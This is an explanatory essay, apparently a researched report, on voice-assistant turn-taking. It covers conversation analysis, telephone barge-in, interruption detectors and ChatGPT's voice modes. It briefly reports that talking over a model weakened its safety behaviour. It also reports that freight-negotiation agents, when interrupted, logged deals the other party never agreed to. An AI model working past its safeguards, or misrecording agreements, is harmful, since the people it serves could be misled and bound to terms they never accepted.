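# Should voice assistants follow human turn-taking or always let themselves be interrupted?

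## How people share the floor, and the question this raises for machines

Voice assistants are programs that people speak to and that answer aloud, such as smart speakers or the voice mode of a chatbot. Turn-taking is how the parties to a conversation settle who speaks when. Many assistants have managed only a crude form of it because they were half-duplex, meaning that, like a two-way radio, they could not listen while speaking. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks, so it can detect a user who starts talking in the middle of an answer. Its designers have to decide what it does next.

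Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to the airport. While the assistant is saying that the express leaves Central station at ten past the hour, the user says, "from North station". The assistant could stop at once and wait, finish its sentence about Central before turning to North station, or keep talking but change the sentence so that it ends with the train from North station.

A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before another speaker takes over, and the floor is the recognised right to speak at a given moment. Overlap is two people speaking at the same time, whether or not they are competing. A speaker yields by stopping and handing over the floor, and holds the floor by continuing to speak through the overlap. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) calls it in-turn adaptation when the assistant keeps the floor but uses what the user just said. The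 paper also sorts what the listener says by intent. A backchannel is a short signal, such as "mhm", that supports the speaker without bidding for the floor. A collaborative contribution, such as "from North station", is a word, correction or question that helps shape the current turn, also without bidding for the floor. An interruption, such as "stop, I've found a taxi", tries to take the floor.

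One view is that the assistant should behave as people do in conversation. Users have a lifetime of conversational habits, and an assistant that shares them is easier to talk to. If it stops for every "mhm", it keeps breaking off its own answers, and if it can take in a correction mid-sentence, nobody has to start again. There is also a worry that people who can silence a machine whenever they like may come to treat other people the same way.

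The opposing view is that a machine should always stop when a person interrupts. The assistant loses nothing by being cut off, and the user can ask for the rest. Users also know better than the system whether they have heard enough. Being able to silence a machine just by speaking gives people a simple form of control, which weakens once the machine starts selecting which interruptions to respond to. Supporters can accept that this departs from ordinary manners, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it said that its deferential voice model would break the norms of human conversation. Both sides therefore rely on assumptions about what those norms are.

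### The rules of 1974

Most later work on turn-taking starts from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). Working from audio recordings of everyday talk, they noticed that people overwhelmingly speak one at a time, even though nobody sets the order of speakers or the length of their turns in advance. They looked for the simplest set of rules that could produce this pattern.

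Turns, on their account, consist of units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes a single word. What matters about a unit is that listeners can tell while it is under way roughly what it will take to finish it. A speaker who gets a turn has the right to one such unit. The point where the unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", meaning that a change of speaker becomes relevant there, though it need not happen. At that point the following rules apply, in this order:

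1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, for instance by asking that person a question by name, the person selected has both the right and the obligation to speak. Nobody else has.
2. If the current speaker has selected no one, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If the current speaker has selected no one and no one else starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.
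4. If the current speaker does continue, the first three rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until someone else takes over.

Five lines of talk among three friends show all of this. Ana says, "Ben, did you book the train?", which selects Ben under the first rule, so Carla would be out of turn if she answered. Ben says, "I did." That selects nobody (an answer does not automatically return the turn to the person who asked), so Carla can use the second rule to come in with "Which one?" Her question names no one, but it can only be meant for Ben, who has just spoken, so it selects him again. He says, "The eight-fifteen," and waits. Neither of the others starts, so he goes on under the third rule: "It was the cheapest by far." The rules now apply again, and Ana says, "That's early." She starts as Ben finishes the word "cheapest", where his sentence could have ended,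 and so she talks over "by far".

That last overlap happens because the first to start gets the turn. Anyone who wants the turn has a reason to start as early as possible, and the earliest polite moment is when they expect the speaker to finish, without waiting to hear it. Speakers often add a name or a "you know" just after that point, so the two voices overlap. The rules that keep most talk to one voice therefore also produce small overlaps in predictable places.

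Sacks and colleagues describe two other practices that bear on the airport example. When two people talk at once, the basic repair is for one of them to stop before finishing a unit, which would be a breach at any other time. Someone who starts second can also take the turn from someone who started first by raising a problem of understanding. In one of their recordings, a guest remarks that the place looks different, a host begins to say what the guest has to see, and another person comes in well after the host with "It does?" The host gives way. Questions about what someone has just said seem to take priority over new remarks.

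Under a strict reading of the rules, though, the user who said "from North station" spoke out of turn, because the assistant was in the middle of a unit and had exclusive rights to it. Hardly anyone would call the remark rude, so the rules need to account for overlaps that people do not mind.

### When two people talk at once

Schegloff, one of the same three authors, gave that account in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000). The paper first sets aside four kinds of overlap in which the speakers are not competing for the turn. In the first, terminal overlap, the next speaker starts just as the current one is finishing, and the overlap ends by itself. The second consists of continuers, which are backchannels such as "uh huh" and "mm hm" that a listener uses to show that an extended turn may go on. In the third, the speaker lets a listener in on condition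 that they help, for example by supplying a name the speaker cannot find or completing a sentence the speaker has begun. The fourth covers things people do together, like laughing or offering congratulations. "From North station" is close to the third kind, although the assistant did not invite it.

These four exemptions are provisional, because any of them can turn into a contest if someone treats it as one. Speakers who are competing get louder, raise their pitch, change pace, stretch a sound, cut a word off or repeat what they have just said. Schegloff found that speakers use these devices at particular moments. A speaker who senses that someone is about to come in may speed up to leave no gap, then slow down once the other person starts. When the rival's sentence is about to end, a speaker may hold a sound until it does, so that the next words can be heard clearly. In one recording, a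 woman complaining about her father's pun holds the "v" of "version" while her mother finishes an overlapping sentence about his driving. After the overlap, there is often a small hitch as the winner lowers their volume, because loud speech begins to sound angry when nobody else is talking.

When two people talk at once, they usually settle who keeps the floor very quickly. Schegloff measures this in beats of about a syllable each. On the first beat, both speakers notice the overlap. On the second, each hears whether the other has stopped, continued as before or become more forceful, and on the third, each can respond to that. Many overlaps end after one beat, a great many of the rest end within a beat of one speaker starting to compete, and the vast majority are over by the third beat. At seven syllables a second, a common estimate for the speed of speech, three beats last a little over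 four tenths of a second.

Some fights for the floor last longer. The same family is in a car on the way to a party, and the mother has claimed that she must have owned a hundred pairs of shoes in her youth. Her husband says she is exaggerating slightly, and she takes this to mean that he is calling her a liar. The daughter starts to say that nobody is talking about lying, while the father starts a joke about the grandmother being a centipede. He restarts more loudly, and she slows down and stretches her words. He almost shouts the first syllable of "centipede", and she breaks off. Schegloff finds no sign that either was using their status in the family to win the turn. Both needed to speak at that moment, because a joke like this goes stale within seconds and a reassurance has to come right after the offence.

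An assistant may have something to say that belongs in only one place, such as a warning that goes with the instruction it has just given. If the user interrupts before the warning, they may never hear it. The evidence from human conversation suggests that this would be a reason for the assistant to keep talking for a few more syllables. It would have much less reason to keep talking through a description of train fares.

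Some speakers who talk over another person want only to get the gist out, not to keep the floor. Others give way and come back. In another of Schegloff's recordings, a woman explaining her weaving starts to speak while her husband is already talking, stops, waits for his sentence to end, and begins again with the same words. Their guest's next question is about her explanation, so she kept the topic even though she had given way. An assistant that stops at once could do the same if it remembered where it was, which weakens the complaint that stopping destroys the answer.

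The simplest way to hold the floor is to keep talking at the same volume and pace, as if nobody else had spoken. Schegloff suggests that this may be the strongest stance of all, because it refuses to recognise that the other person is speaking. An assistant that cannot hear its user, or ignores what it hears, does the same thing. Its designers may think of this behaviour as neutral, but a listener used to talking with people could take it as a snub.

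The turn-taking system requires that an overlap end, but it doesn't determine who should give way. Beyond that requirement, Schegloff writes, "it is a matter of indifference who withdraws". Always stopping for the user is therefore compatible with one-at-a-time conversation. It does add a fixed rule about who gives way, which people instead work out during each overlap, syllable by syllable.

### Two tenths of a second

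People in conversation switch speakers very fast. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities, and found that speakers of all ten generally avoid overlap and keep silences short. It timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings, and *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the overall mean as 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds on average, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. All ten averages were within about a quarter of a second of the cross-language mean. In every language, people answered sooner when the answer was "yes" rather than "no", and when the questioner was looking at them.

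Later figures vary. *From text to talk* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2022) covers conversations in a much wider set of languages, and *Human turn-taking development* cites it for an average gap of 59 milliseconds across 24 of them. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversations in the Australian language Garrwa, reports an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer. That is one and a half times as long as in the slowest of the ten languages, though the study notes that differences in method rule out a direct comparison.

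Such speed is puzzling because people need longer than that to prepare to speak. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, compare the gaps between turns with research on how long speech takes to produce. In laboratory tests, people need about 600 milliseconds from seeing a picture to starting to name it: 175 to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word and 350 to assemble its sounds. They need about 1,500 milliseconds to start a sentence describing a simple scene. If listeners waited for the other person to stop before preparing, gaps would be several times longer than they are.

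Even with an answer ready, listeners who waited for silence before speaking would reply more slowly than most people do. Speech contains brief silences inside consonants like "t" and "k", so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that a silence isn't one of these. Choosing between two prepared responses takes another 350 milliseconds, for a total of 550. But in the recordings that Levinson and Torreira review, between 70 and 82 per cent of changes of speaker happen within 500 milliseconds. Most of the time, then, the next speaker must have predicted both roughly what the current speaker was going to say and when the turn would end.

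In one quiz experiment, people seemed to start preparing their answers before the question had ended. Some questions revealed the answer early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others only at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). Recordings of brain activity showed a pattern associated with speech production within half a second of the answer becoming available, even when much of the question was still to come. The pattern was clearer when participants had to answer aloud than in a second experiment, where they only had to remember the questions.

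The laboratory delays may not fully apply to real conversation. *Word frequency and cognitive effort in turns-at-talk* argues that a picture in an experiment appears without warning, while a turn in conversation comes with a rich context, so 600 milliseconds may overstate the time people need to start speaking. People would then need to predict less, but they would still need to predict. *Timing in Conversation*, a later assessment of Levinson and Torreira's model, finds strong evidence that listeners grasp what a speaker means before the speaker has finished.

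A machine therefore can't easily match human timing by waiting for silence. If it composes an answer only after detecting silence, it will reply late by human standards, and people read meaning into delays. Levinson and Torreira cite findings that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with unwelcome responses, such as refusals, and that listeners in experiments start to infer reluctance at about 600 milliseconds. When a user speaks over the assistant, it also has to guess where the user's sentence is going to tell, within two or three syllables, whether "from" is the start of a helpful correction or a bid for the floor.

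### Who may interrupt, and where

Although turn timing is similar across the ten languages, cultures can differ in how they treat overlapping speech. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner among friends and found that the New Yorkers talked over one another to show interest. To them, a listener who waited in silence could seem bored. Guests from California and England, following their own norms, took the same overlaps for interruptions and tended to stop. *Turn‐Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed‐Hearing Dyads* mentions ethnographic reports that Italian speakers tolerate simultaneous speech more than English speakers do.

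This kind of evidence is weaker than the timing data because it rests on close observation of a few settings, or on travellers' and ethnographers' impressions. Stivers and colleagues note that people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of a fraction of a second can feel like a fundamental difference in character, which is a reason to treat such impressions with caution. Still, Tannen was describing how speakers feel when someone overlaps them, and average timings are a poor measure of that. An assistant with one fixed threshold for giving way will seem pushy to some users and too passive to others.

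Roles matter at least as much. Sacks and colleagues describe a range of systems for exchanging talk. Conversation is at one end, where participants allocate one turn at a time, and formal debate is at the other, where a formula sets the order of all the turns beforehand. Meetings fall in between. The chair has the right to speak first and after each other speaker, and can use those turns to choose who goes next. A chair may stop a member who has gone on too long, and a judge may cut off a lawyer in mid-sentence, but the lawyer may not do the same to the judge. Broadcast interviewers break into answers they think evasive. Each of these people is following a human norm that gives them a right the person they are interrupting lacks.

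Rank can also determine more directly who speaks. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ethel Albert's account of public discussion in Burundi, where people spoke in order of seniority, though a prince could go before his elders. Juniors could argue against the previous speaker once they had declared that he was older and knew best. Servants were to speak only when spoken to. A machine that falls silent whenever a person speaks therefore has a human precedent in how subordinates behave, rather than in how friends do.

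### What people do and what they hold each other to

"Following human norms" could therefore mean doing what people usually do or doing what they hold each other to. People often overlap in conversation. *Social Context Matters for Turn‐Taking Dynamics* cites estimates that between 25 and 50 per cent of utterances start before the previous speaker has finished. But overlaps are usually brief. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk, and found both parties speaking at once for 3.8 per cent of the time. Of 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73 per cent involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement, so most were not attempts to take the floor.

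The phoneticians Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund argue that people cannot be aiming for one speaker at a time, because in their recordings about 40 per cent of changes of speaker involved overlap and fewer than one in a hundred came within 10 milliseconds of a perfect join. Levinson and Torreira reply that people do not even perceive a gap or overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds, so the 10-millisecond standard was too strict. Their stronger argument is that when two people do talk at once, one of them quickly drops out. This can show that they were trying to avoid overlap, which a count of overlaps cannot. Schegloff makes the general point that people may be aiming at something even if they often fail to achieve it.

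The way people handle interruptions is evidence that taking turns is a norm. They say "excuse me" when they break in, complain when others interrupt them, and teach their children not to interrupt. *Prediction of Turn-Ends Based on Anticipation of Upcoming Words* points out that listeners also find meaning in departures from prompt, orderly turn-taking, so that even a short silence can suggest disagreement.

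An assistant trained to reproduce recorded conversation would learn to keep talking through many interruptions, since the people recorded by Lu and colleagues yielded to fewer than half of them. But that rate combines speakers who had good reason to go on with speakers who were being rude, and it doesn't show whether the person who interrupted had grounds for complaint. Designers who want the assistant to respect entitlements need to decide what it is to its user, which recordings can't tell them. A conversational equal may finish its sentence, and a user who cuts in owes it some small courtesy, whereas a servant stops and is owed nothing. People who fear that habits will spread from machines to people are mostly worried about that courtesy, because a user who never has to offer it gets no practice.

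## Telephone systems that stop when the caller speaks

Assistants that stop whenever the user speaks follow a rule engineers developed for telephone menus. Early menus that accepted speech played a recorded list of options and started listening only when it ended, so callers who already knew what they wanted had to wait. Keypad menus let callers interrupt at any point, because a key's tone is easy to tell from a recorded voice. A spoken answer is harder to detect because some of the recording comes back down the line as an echo, which a system listening while the recording played could mistake for the caller.

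Engineers use "barge-in" to mean both a user speaking over a system's speech and the function that makes the system stop when this happens. Under a policy of unconditional yielding, the system stops whenever the user speaks, whatever the user says.

By the mid-1990s engineers could cancel the echo of the system's prompts, and they generally assumed that callers interrupted to save time. Heins, Franzke and colleagues (1997), in *Turn-Taking as a Design Principle for Barge-In in Spoken Language Systems*, suspected that callers were also behaving as they would in conversation. At the phone company US West, they built a spoken version of a call-blocking service and had 20 adults who had never used speech recognition try it in a laboratory furnished like a living room. The researchers told half of them that they could interrupt the prompts and left the other half to discover this themselves.

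Both groups first interrupted after three or four exchanges on average, and participants went on to interrupt in 46 per cent of exchanges. Of the 872 interruptions, 788 came at the end of a phrase. Nobody gave an answer before the prompt had offered it, although participants heard "To confirm, say OKAY. To cancel, say cancel" sixteen times on average. Heins and colleagues concluded that callers were following the turn-taking rules that Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson had described for conversation between people.

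The prompts partly explain this timing. Each option ended a phrase, so callers who answered as soon as they heard the right word would interrupt at a phrase boundary whether or not they meant to be polite. But callers who cared only about speed could have learned to answer earlier, and none did. They timed their interruptions politely even though the system would have stopped for them at any moment. A few callers did interrupt too soon, choosing before they had heard the whole menu, and they got lost and had to back out.

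### From the first sound to silence

When a caller speaks over the prompt, a system with barge-in has five things to do:

1. Remove its own voice from the incoming sound. The system has a copy of what it is playing, so software can estimate how that will sound as an echo and subtract it. This is echo cancellation.
2. Detect speech. Voice activity detection is software that decides from the sound alone whether someone is speaking. The detector that Ström and Seneff, in *Intelligent Barge-In in Conversational Systems*, described in 2000 measured how loud each short slice of sound was and whether it had the regular vibration of a voice. Vowels usually passed both tests. Soft consonants often failed, so the software also kept 200 milliseconds of sound on either side.
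3. Stop playback. The telephone-style voice bot in *TASTE2* (2026) does this as soon as silence turns into voice, before its speech recogniser has made out any words.
4. Discard the unspoken remainder. Modern systems produce speech faster than they play it, so several sentences may be waiting in a queue, or buffer. Unless the system empties the buffer, the caller will hear the rest of an answer that no longer applies.
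5. Record how much the caller heard, so that the next reply doesn't rely on words that never reached them.

The system's record should cover both what the caller heard before interrupting and what they could have guessed from it. Ström and Seneff imagine a system listing the Chinese cities it knows, starting with "Beijing, Guangzhou, Harbin." A caller who interrupts there will probably name one of those three rather than Shanghai, which comes later in the list. But if the list begins "Northern Europe, Southern Europe, Eastern Europe," a caller can sensibly say "Western Europe" without having heard it.

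All this takes time, and the system is talking throughout. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, measured the delay in agents that negotiate freight prices. They built two of the agents from a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser, one with the open-source framework Pipecat and the other with LiveKit. A program played the haulier, using recorded lines.

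The LiveKit agent's default setting required half a second of speech before it would stop. Sound took about 0.14 seconds to reach it over the internet and 0.12 seconds to come back. Assume also that 0.1 seconds of the agent's speech has already reached the caller's device and will play regardless, and that the agent speaks three words a second. The caller then hears it go on for

0.5 + 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.86 seconds,

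or about two and a half words. If the agent says "I've booked you for Tuesday at nine from Central" and the caller says "Wednesday" straight after "Tuesday", the agent will get through "at nine" and half of "from".

Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.88 seconds for this agent. Their Pipecat agent needed only 0.2 seconds of speech and ran on the same computer as the simulated caller. It stopped after 0.34 seconds, or about one word. People settle the vast majority of overlaps within about 0.4 seconds, so the Pipecat agent gave way at a human pace, while the first agent took about twice as long.

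### Two ways to get it wrong

A false stop happens when the system stops talking although the caller was not trying to take a turn, such as when the caller coughs. A missed stop happens when the system keeps talking through a real interruption. Stopping for "mhm" is a false stop by the standards of human conversation, but it is correct under unconditional yielding.

When the detector has picked up only a fifth of a second of "mm", the caller may be saying "mhm" or starting to say "Mm, no, that's the wrong day." If the system stops immediately, it will cut off its answer to many callers who were only agreeing. If it waits another half second, it can usually distinguish the two, but callers with an objection will have to talk over it for that long. Loudness thresholds involve a similar tradeoff, since one high enough to exclude a television will also exclude callers with quiet voices. A better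 detector can reduce both needless stops and late or missed interruptions, but changing the settings on the same detector reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Failing to stop when callers spoke was the bigger problem at US West, where the detector missed the speech entirely in 8 per cent of exchanges. Heins and colleagues suggested varying the detector's threshold during the prompt. It would be lower just after the system named an option, when callers tended to speak, and higher between those points, when a sound was more likely to be noise.

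The telephone industry mostly preferred to risk false stops. In 2004, W3C, which sets web standards, published VoiceXML 2.0, a language for writing telephone dialogues. Barge-in, which lets callers interrupt a prompt, is on by default and comes in two types. With "speech", the prompt stops as soon as the system detects speech, whether or not it understands a word. With "hotword", the prompt stops only when the caller has said a complete phrase that the system is listening for, and the system ignores anything else.

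W3C let each platform choose its own default barge-in type. Barkan (2004), an engineer at Cisco, wrote on the standard's mailing list that "speech" was probably the more common choice because it avoids what the standard calls the "stutter" effect, in which callers break off and start again because they doubt that the system has heard them. Nuance's *Using barge-in*, a manual for one telephone platform, describes the same default. Stopping whenever the caller spoke became normal because it was quick and reassured callers that the system was listening.

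Even then, barge-in had exceptions. The standard advises designers to disable it for any warning, legal notice or advertisement that the caller must hear in full, and the system then discards anything the caller says while the message plays. That may be right for a warning, but making callers listen to an advertisement benefits the company, which is one reason to be wary of letting designers decide when a machine may keep talking.

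Unlike these telephone systems, smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo ignored speech until someone said a wake word, a name such as "Alexa" that signals a request. A user who had heard enough of a recipe had to say "Alexa, stop", because "stop" alone did nothing. In a kitchen with the radio on and several people talking, a speaker that fell silent at every voice would seldom finish a sentence. The wake word prevented nearly all of those false stops, but it also made the speaker miss every interruption that didn't begin with it. People don't normally have to say someone's name to interrupt them, so users had to learn to do this with the speaker.

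### A price for each error

Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, turned the choice between the two errors into a calculation. In their model, the user has the floor, the system has it, both claim it or neither does. The last two cases each count as two states, according to who had the floor before, which makes six. The system can't observe directly whether the user wants the floor, so it estimates how probable each state is and takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

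$$C(A) = \sum_{S \in \Sigma} P(s = S \mid O) \cdot C(A, S)$$

Here $A$ is an action, such as keeping or releasing the floor, and $\Sigma$ is the set of six states. $P(s = S \mid O)$ is the probability that the conversation is in state $S$, given everything the system can observe, $O$. $C(A, S)$ is the cost of taking action $A$ in state $S$.

The costs follow from the principle, taken from Sacks and colleagues, that people try to keep gaps and overlaps to a minimum. An action that ends a gap or an overlap is free. While the system is speaking, it can go wrong in two ways. Stopping when the user did not want the floor has a fixed cost, $C_S$. Talking on when the user does want it costs $C_O(\tau)$, which can grow with $\tau$, the time the overlap has lasted. (Cutting in on the user and leaving a silence have costs of their own.)

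If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the floor, continuing has an expected cost of $p \cdot C_O(\tau)$ and stopping has one of $(1-p) \cdot C_S$. The system should therefore stop when

$$p > \frac{C_S}{C_S + C_O(\tau)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false stop carries a penalty of 1,000 and an overlap carries a penalty of 1 for each millisecond it has lasted. After 200 milliseconds of overlap, the system should stop only if the estimated probability that the user wants the floor is at least 83 per cent. After one second, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

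If $C_S$ is zero, the system should stop at the slightest chance that the user wants to speak. Always stopping therefore makes sense if false stops do no harm. That assumption is close to the argument that an assistant loses nothing by being cut off, but a user who only said "mhm" misses the rest of the sentence.

Raux and Eskenazi used the model to decide when a caller had finished speaking, on a public telephone line for bus times, but did not test it on barge-in. In ten days of live calls, 171 with the model and 148 with a fixed waiting time, the system replied 193 milliseconds sooner on average when using the model and did not cut callers off more often. That is good evidence for weighing how bad each error is against how likely it is, but the researchers set the penalties for errors by hand. They suggested asking users how much each kind of error bothers them, which is also needed to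 judge whether a system should always yield.

### Stopping without losing the thread

A false stop does less damage if the system can recover from it. Ström and Seneff tried two ways of doing this at MIT, in telephone systems for weather, flights and traffic. In the first, the system lowered the volume of the prompt when someone seemed to be speaking, then stopped the prompt if it classified the sound as a meaningful utterance and turned the volume back up if not. Users in informal tests found this artificial. In the second, the system stopped at once and, if the sound was a false alarm, said "um" and resumed from the last phrase boundary. Some users were amused to hear a synthetic voice hesitate, but they understood what it was doing.

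Ström and Seneff borrowed another technique from human conversation for prompts that callers were not allowed to interrupt. The system roughly tripled the strength of its voice signal for a second and a half, much as the speakers Schegloff studied get louder to keep a turn. Ström and Seneff report that most users understood this without explanation, but not whether anyone minded.

Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues (2013), in *Continuously Predicting and Processing Barge-in During a Live Spoken Dialogue Task*, tested resumption on public callers to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. One version, which took 1,027 calls, stopped when it detected speech and asked the caller to try again if it had not understood. The other, which took 892 calls, tried to predict whether it would understand the sound while it was still coming in. Speech recognisers guess at the words as they hear them, and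 this version scored each guess by how likely it was to stay unchanged. It paused the prompt when a score was high enough. If no other convincing guess followed within about a second, it resumed the prompt from slightly before the break, as in "Ok, sixty – sixty one C". After each resumption it required a higher score before pausing again, on the assumption that the line was noisy.

If the system had paused at every detected sound, 64 per cent of its decisions would have been wrong pauses and 36 per cent right ones. Prediction cut wrong pauses to 39 per cent of decisions, but also cut right ones to 26 per cent.

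Callers seemed to prefer the new version. In stages of a call where the system failed to understand something said over its prompt, 33 per cent of callers hung up on the new version and 48 per cent on the standard one. In other stages, about 8 per cent hung up on either. The comparison is a little uneven because the standard version had barge-in switched off at some points, and because of a logging fault there is no count of how many interruptions were real. The test also compared carrying on with asking a confused question, so it supports resuming after a false stop but doesn't show whether to stop in the first place.

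Selfridge and colleagues argue that a system should yield only to speech that matters more than its own, and that speech it can't understand usually matters less. This is reasonable on a bus information line where most of what the system couldn't understand was probably background noise. But a caller whose accent the recogniser handles badly would find the system hard to stop, and telling that caller to repeat the request, as the researchers suggest, may not help.

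### Filters in current systems

Systems built from separate components still face the same choice, with better tools. *X-Talk* (2025) describes one that resumes playback after a false interruption, which it identifies as a sound that lasts less than half a second, has a transcript that is empty or a single letter or digit, or contains only words from a list of fillers. These rules need little computation, but they may cause the system to ignore a sharp "no", which can take less than half a second to say. Other systems use personal voice activity detection, which, as *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) explains, reacts only to the voice of the user it is serving. This prevents interruptions from televisions and bystanders, but it can't distinguish the user's "mhm" from the user's "wait".

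To do that, software has to consider what the user means. In *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a small language model to check the recording so far, every fraction of a second, for signs that the speaker is trying to take over. It stops the system only after three positive results in a row. They compared it with four existing systems on SID-Bench, a test they made from about ten hours of audio, mostly Chinese and English conversations between people. Of its 3,700 clips, 2,200 contain a real interruption, 1,000 contain only backchannels or fillers, and 500 are noise or near-silence. They measured delay from the first word that shows an intention to interrupt.

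| System | What makes it stop | False stops, share of all clips | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMN-VAD | any detected speech | 84% | 0 s |
| Freeze-Omni | voice activity detection | 53% | 0.17 s |
| FireRedChat | personal voice activity detection | 48% | 1.05 s |
| Moshi (no Chinese clips) | a single speech model's own behaviour | 12% | 2.52 s |
| Xia and colleagues' detector | a language model's judgement of intent | 12% | 0.39 s |

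In the first four rows, false stops fall as the delay rises. The new detector largely avoids this trade-off, matching the most cautious system on false stops while reacting in well under half a second. It had some advantages in this comparison. Xia and colleagues trained it on conversations they had labelled in the same way as the test. Also, the delay for Moshi is measured until it falls silent, while the delay for the voice activity detectors is measured only until detection.

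The 84 per cent also overstates how badly the simplest detector does. Many clips begin with a backchannel that turns into an interruption, as in "yeah, but…", and the benchmark counts a stop on "yeah" as false. FSMN-VAD made about 3,100 false stops. Even if it stopped in every clip that contained only a backchannel, at least 1,900 of those stops must have come in clips where the person went on to interrupt. A supporter of unconditional yielding would say that in those clips it had merely stopped early.

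Some developers still don't get filters of this kind by default. In November 2026, Popoca Moran and colleagues played short backchannels such as "ajá" (Spanish for "uh-huh") while their freight agents were speaking. The Pipecat agent stopped after 26 of the 28 it heard and the LiveKit agent after 21 of 22, and they typically stayed silent for two to three seconds before speaking again.

Some interruptions caused a worse problem than a pause, because the agent recorded a deal the haulier had not agreed to. In one call, the haulier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The Pipecat agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen…", the haulier said "Ok", and the agent stopped, registered an agreement at 16,500 and hung up. Much the same thing happened in 3 of the 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of the 15 LiveKit calls. It never happened with GPT-Live, an OpenAI speech model that itself determines when to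 stop. These are small numbers from one person's recorded voice, but the cause is clear. The system had stopped speaking without correcting its record, which still contained its whole planned message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal. The language model treated "Ok" as the answer to that question, which the haulier had never heard.

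## ChatGPT's voice modes, from stopping on demand to deciding when to stop

Engineers added barge-in to telephone menus mostly to save callers time. In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, raised the possibility in two sentences that a voice that always lets users interrupt might change how they treat other people. Extended use "might influence social norms", OpenAI wrote. It gave the example that its models were "deferential" and let users interrupt and "take the mic" at any time, which people expect of an AI but which would be "anti-normative in human interactions".

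OpenAI described its product, made a claim about human manners, and guessed that the product might affect those manners. The claim is right that people have no general licence to interrupt at any moment, since nobody has one under the rules of Sacks and colleagues. It is wrong about much of the talk that starts during someone else's turn, because people accept backchannels and helpful corrections without complaint. The card contains no measurement or anecdote to support the guess. On emotional attachment, the same passage does report that some early users had told the model things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI said it would study emotional reliance further, as well as how audio features might drive behaviour, but it didn't mention interruptions again.

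People who are allowed to interrupt don't necessarily do so rudely. At US West, callers who could cut in anywhere mostly waited for the end of a phrase. To find out whether an assistant that yields to interruptions changes people's manners, OpenAI would have had to record how users interrupt the assistant and then how they interrupt each other. It reported only an effect on the model. Anecdotal evidence suggested that talking over the model, deliberately or by accident, made its safety behaviour less robust.

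### Three designs

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three successive designs for ChatGPT's voice mode. In the first, one model turned the user's speech into text, a large language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Each model had to wait for the one before it, so answers were slow. The language model also received only the words, so it could not tell a murmured "right" from a sharp one.

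The second design, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* describes it as impressive at its launch in the summer of 2024 but increasingly limited as people got used to it. The model could hear tone of voice, but it still couldn't start on a reply until the user had finished. A turn detector, a small component outside the main model, decided when the user was done. Uberti and Malkani (2026) of OpenAI explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such a detector cuts the user off if it guesses too soon and makes the assistant seem sluggish if it guesses too late.

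Software outside the model also handled interruptions. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide for developers who build on speech models of this type, explains that by default the server cancels the answer in progress when voice activity detection picks up the user's speech, then deletes the unheard part from the model's record. The speech model doesn't decide whether to stop. If ChatGPT's own app worked the same way, the deference that OpenAI described in 2024 came from the software around the model.

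OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* explains how developers can adjust the detector. The default mode has a threshold for loudness and a setting for how much silence ends a turn. Another mode estimates from the user's words whether they have finished, and waits longer after a trailing "ummm". This helps the assistant avoid cutting in too early, but OpenAI doesn't describe it as a way to tell a backchannel from an interruption. In *Gpt-realtime-2 + LiveKit*, a support-forum thread, a developer called James_Lau tried various settings without success. Someone replied that the default detector responds only to the energy of the sound, so an "ok" from the user will trigger it whatever the threshold.

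Developers can avoid this by stopping the detector from cancelling answers or by replacing it with push-to-talk, in which the user holds down a key to speak and pressing the key cancels any answer in progress. Unlike "mhm", a key press clearly shows that the user wants a turn. OpenAI says push-to-talk works surprisingly well for some apps.

OpenAI launched the third design, GPT-Live, on 8 July 2026 and made it the default for ChatGPT's voice mode. More than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. GPT-Live is full-duplex, and many times a second it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking and stay quiet while they think. It delegates harder questions to another model in the background while it keeps the conversation going.

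Uberti and Malkani write that this design puts the voice model in control of the conversation. Audio no longer passes through a turn detector, but ChatGPT still needs turns to display a transcript. A server estimates whose turn it was from partial transcripts and timing, and revises the estimate as more speech arrives, without affecting when the voice speaks. If the assistant said "okay" while the user was talking, the server usually doesn't show it as a separate message.

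### How a model listens while it speaks

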